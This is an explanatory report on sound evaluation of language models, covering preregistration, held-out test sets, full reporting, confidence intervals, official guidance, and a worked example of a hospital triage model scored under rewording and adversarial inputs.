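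The evidence that preregistration works comes from research on people. In a large project that repeated published psychology experiments, 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Vaccaro cites later work in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. We would expect this if preregistration reduced selective reporting. But researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways, or study different questions, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference preregistration caused.

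According to *Reproducibility* (2025), researchers report that preregistration adds stress and lengthens projects, though they recommend it overall. The same paper notes that publishers of AI research don't require preregistration.

Preregistration is also easier to fake with language models than with human volunteers, because a researcher can run an experiment in an afternoon for a few dollars, look at the results, and register the plan the next morning. A registered plan is more credible if the researcher couldn't have seen the results, for example because someone else holds the test cases or collects them later.

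A fixed plan could also discourage people from following up surprises, though many are worth the effort. Vaccaro would let researchers run any further analysis they like, as long as they label it exploratory. This works well for most tests, but an attack test needs more freedom. A good attacker adapts to the model, so a list of attacks fixed in advance may be too weak. The plan can instead fix the threat model and a minimum amount of effort, and the tester can add stronger attacks. An extra attack can't raise robust accuracy, so a company can't use one to improve its model's score.

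### Keeping some cases locked away

A locked test set is a group of cases that nobody uses until the model, prompt and settings are final. It prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, whether or not they have registered a plan.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using two to five cases to explore, 70–80% of the cases for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. It calls tuning on the cases reserved for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. The advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union.

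Scoring a model only on the held-back cases makes the final score less precise. If a test has 500 cases and the evaluator holds back 100, a model with 80% accuracy gets a final score with a margin of error of almost eight percentage points. The network notes that the percentages for splitting the cases are only a rule of thumb, and that with few cases it may be better to tune less and hold back more.

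Test questions are also hard to keep secret, because an evaluator has to send them to the developer's computers to test a model that runs there. An outside organisation can at least keep the answers secret and replace the questions regularly. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST, the US standards institute, has started a programme that tests models on data withheld from them beforehand, beginning with models that process both images and text.

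### Publishing every run

Neither a registered plan nor a locked test stops a company from withholding a bad result. Readers can check for this only if the company lists every run and every excluded case, including tests it abandoned. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to keep full logs of the inputs, the model's answers and any automated judge's decisions.

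*Auditing the Audit* (2026) recommends publishing a dated list of the errors found during an evaluation. Each entry states how the error was found, which scores it affected and what the wrong numbers were, so that readers can see how much the results changed.

Publishing everything can expose private medical information in the logs, and the published questions may end up in a later model's training data. An evaluator can often publish the score on every case without the text of the cases, and release the text once the test is no longer in use.

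When a developer has tried many settings, readers also need to know how many. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the best score that a developer can expect for each tuning budget. If $F(v)$ is the share of settings that score at most $v$, and $F(v^-)$ the share that score less than $v$, the expected best score of $n$ random tries is

$$\sum_v v\,\big[F(v)^n-F(v^-)^n\big].$$

Suppose half of all possible prompts score 80%, another 40% score 84%, and the remaining 10% score 88%. A developer can expect 82.4% from one random prompt, 85.5% from the best of five and 87.5% from the best of 20. If one company reports the best of five prompts and its rival the best of 20, the rival will look two points better even if the models are equally good. Reporting the whole curve of expected best score against number of prompts tried makes the comparison fair. The developer still needs a locked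 test, because the scores from the search may be inflated.

### Margins of error for related questions

A confidence interval helps readers avoid treating a small, lucky lead as real. If $\bar s$ is a model's accuracy on $n$ independent questions, the 95% interval is approximately

$$\bar s\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\bar s(1-\bar s)}{n}}.$$

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as ten questions about the same passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong, so they provide less information than ten unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a formula that allows for this. When every group has $m$ questions and the results for two questions in the same group have correlation $\rho$, it widens the interval by a factor of about

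$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

MGSM, for example, contains 250 maths questions, each in ten languages. Miller found that the correct confidence interval was 1.88 times as wide as the simple one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between languages. The ratio was 3.05 on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

Asking each question several times also reduces the noise, but only up to a point. In an example where questions are spread evenly from those the model always gets wrong to those it always gets right, Miller calculates that a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the score by a third. Even unlimited repeats would reduce it by only two-thirds, and reducing it further would require more questions.

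To compare two models on the same questions, Miller recommends first calculating the difference between their scores on each question. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting the scores cancels out this shared difficulty, which usually gives a narrower confidence interval for the difference.

An interval also depends on what the score is meant to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes between accuracy on the exact questions in a test and accuracy on all similar questions. If a model always gives the same answers, one run shows its accuracy on the exact questions with no uncertainty, but its accuracy on similar questions remains uncertain. One model can therefore be clearly better than another on a particular test even when it is unclear which is better at that kind of question.

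### Official guidance

Official guidance now includes many of these remedies, but it is voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide for comment in January 2026. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft covers uncertainty, results for individual questions, transcripts of the model's answers and claims that go no further than the evidence. The Princeton researchers want it to include more on reliability, such as how much results vary between runs and how they change when someone rewords the questions.

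The international network's guide, published in July 2026, builds on the NIST draft. It calls preregistration best practice and advises evaluators to approve the experiments and a draft of the report before they get access to the model. This makes it harder for them to see the results before deciding what to test and report. The guide doesn't cover adversarial testing or how to interpret the results, so an evaluator who follows it still has to decide how to combine scores for ordinary and attacked inputs.

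### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a hospital wants to use a language model to sort messages from patients into three groups: see a doctor today, see a doctor this week, or no appointment needed. Before running the model, the hospital publishes this plan:

1. **Cases.** Draw 262 patients at random from those who sent at least four messages last year, and take four messages from each. Leave out patients who don't give permission.
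2. **Answer keys.** Three nurses sort every message, and their majority answer is key A. Three doctors do the same for key B. If all three disagree, they discuss the message until two agree.
3. **Rewording.** Volunteers retell each message in their own words, and a nurse checks that the medical facts are the same.
4. **Attacks.** The attacker wants to change the model's answer, sees only its answers, and may add one sentence of up to 20 words that has nothing to do with the illness. A program tries 200 sentences per message, using the earlier answers to guide the search.
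5. **Model.** Use one named version with a fixed prompt, and settings that make it give the same answer every time. Count a missing answer as wrong.
6. **Results.** Report all six combinations of input and key. Let the model reply to patients by itself only if its lowest score is at least 75%. Let it put messages in order for a nurse to read if its expected accuracy in use is at least 80% under both keys.

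Twelve patients refuse, which leaves 250 patients and 1,000 messages. The hospital runs everything and publishes this table:

| | Key A (nurses) | Key B (doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Messages as patients wrote them | 88% ± 2.5 | 84% ± 2.9 |
| Reworded messages | 85% ± 2.8 | 81% ± 3.1 |
| Messages under attack | 52% ± 3.9 | 47% ± 3.9 |

The last row shows robust accuracy across all 200 added sentences. The margins assume a correlation of 0.2 between the results for two messages from the same patient, which makes them about 26% wider than they would be for 1,000 unrelated messages.

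Rewording probably lowers accuracy a little. Accuracy fell from 88% to 85%, with 70 messages going from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right. If the same allowance for related messages applies, comparing the two versions of each message gives a margin of error of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the three-point drop. If the hospital treated the two rows as separate samples, the margin would be 3.8 points, too wide to rule out chance.

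### How to hide the 47%

The company that sells the model could truthfully advertise it as "88% accurate" by reporting only the result scored against the nurses' answer key and leaving out the other five.

If someone asks about attacks, the company could also truthfully say that "59% of correct answers survive attack", because 520 of the 880 answers that were correct under key A survived. This figure is higher than 52% because it leaves out the 120 messages that the model got wrong before the attack. A reader of both claims still wouldn't know that the model's accuracy is 47% under attack when the doctors decide what is correct.

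The company could go further and accept an answer that matches either key. Suppose the nurses and doctors disagree about 80 messages, and the model matches the nurses on 60 and the doctors on 20. It also gets 820 of the other 920 right. Its score is then 900 messages, or 90%, which is higher than any number in the table. Accepting either answer can be reasonable when both are medically defensible, but the company would have to choose that rule before seeing the scores.

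A stricter score than the lowest one in the table would count an answer as correct only if it survives the attack and matches both the nurses' key and the doctors' key. If 465 answers meet that standard, the model is only 46.5% accurate.

### The average, the lowest score or the whole table

The average of the six scores, 72.8%, has no useful meaning here because it weights the scores as if a third of all messages will be under attack. It would also rise to 76.9% if the hospital added two more kinds of rewording with the same scores as the first, even though the model would be no better.

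An average is useful when its weights match how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose the hospital expects 70% of messages to resemble the originals, 29% to resemble the reworded ones and 1% to contain something as confusing as the attacks. The expected accuracy under key A is then

$$0.70\times88+0.29\times85+0.01\times52\approx86.8\%,$$

and under key B it is 82.8%. Both are above 80%, so the hospital can use the model to put messages in order for a nurse. The hospital shouldn't average the two keys in the same way, because nurses and doctors aren't two kinds of patient. It has to decide whose judgement should count, or show that the decision would be the same under both.

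The lowest score matters more when someone can choose the worst inputs, or when the hospital can't tolerate failure on any of the listed conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. The model scored 47%, below the hospital's 75% minimum for replying to patients by itself. Passing wouldn't have proved that the model was safe, because a stronger attack might lower the score.

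The lowest of many noisy scores tends to be too low, just as the highest tends to be too high. If 60 hospitals each tested a model on 50 messages and its true accuracy was 88% everywhere, the lowest score would typically be in the mid-seventies. Here the attacked scores are more than 25 points below all the others, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

Someone choosing between models, or trying to improve one, needs the whole table. A rival model might score 86% and 82% on the original messages, 84% and 80% on the reworded ones, and 61% and 57% under attack. It is slightly worse on ordinary messages but much better under attack, so the choice depends on where the hospital will use the model. The first model's developers can also see from the table where to start, because rewording lowers its score by three points under either key, while the attacks lower it by 36 or 37.

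### Testing a surprise on new cases

While reading the errors, a nurse notices that the model got ten of the 40 messages about children (25%) wrong under key A. Its error rate on the other messages was about 11%. The hospital hadn't planned to look at messages about children, so it reports this as an exploratory finding.

The finding might be luck. If the true error rate were 12% for every kind of message, a group of 40 would have ten or more errors only about 1.7% of the time. But if the nurse had looked at 30 separate groups of that size, at least one would have looked this bad about 41% of the time. Nobody recorded how many groups the nurse looked at, so the hospital can't correct for that number.

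To find out, the hospital registers a second plan. It will collect 300 new messages about children and 300 about adults, each from a different patient, and have the nurses sort them without seeing the model's answers. It will keep the model and prompt unchanged and treat the problem as confirmed only if the 95% interval for the difference in error rates is entirely above zero.

The model gets 57 of the new messages about children wrong (19%) and 33 of those about adults (11%). The difference is 8 percentage points, with a margin of error of 5.7, so the hospital concludes that the weakness is real. The error rate for children is lower than the 25% that first caught the nurse's attention, as regression to the mean would predict. The hospital publishes both results and uses the 19% to decide whether a nurse should read every message about a child first.
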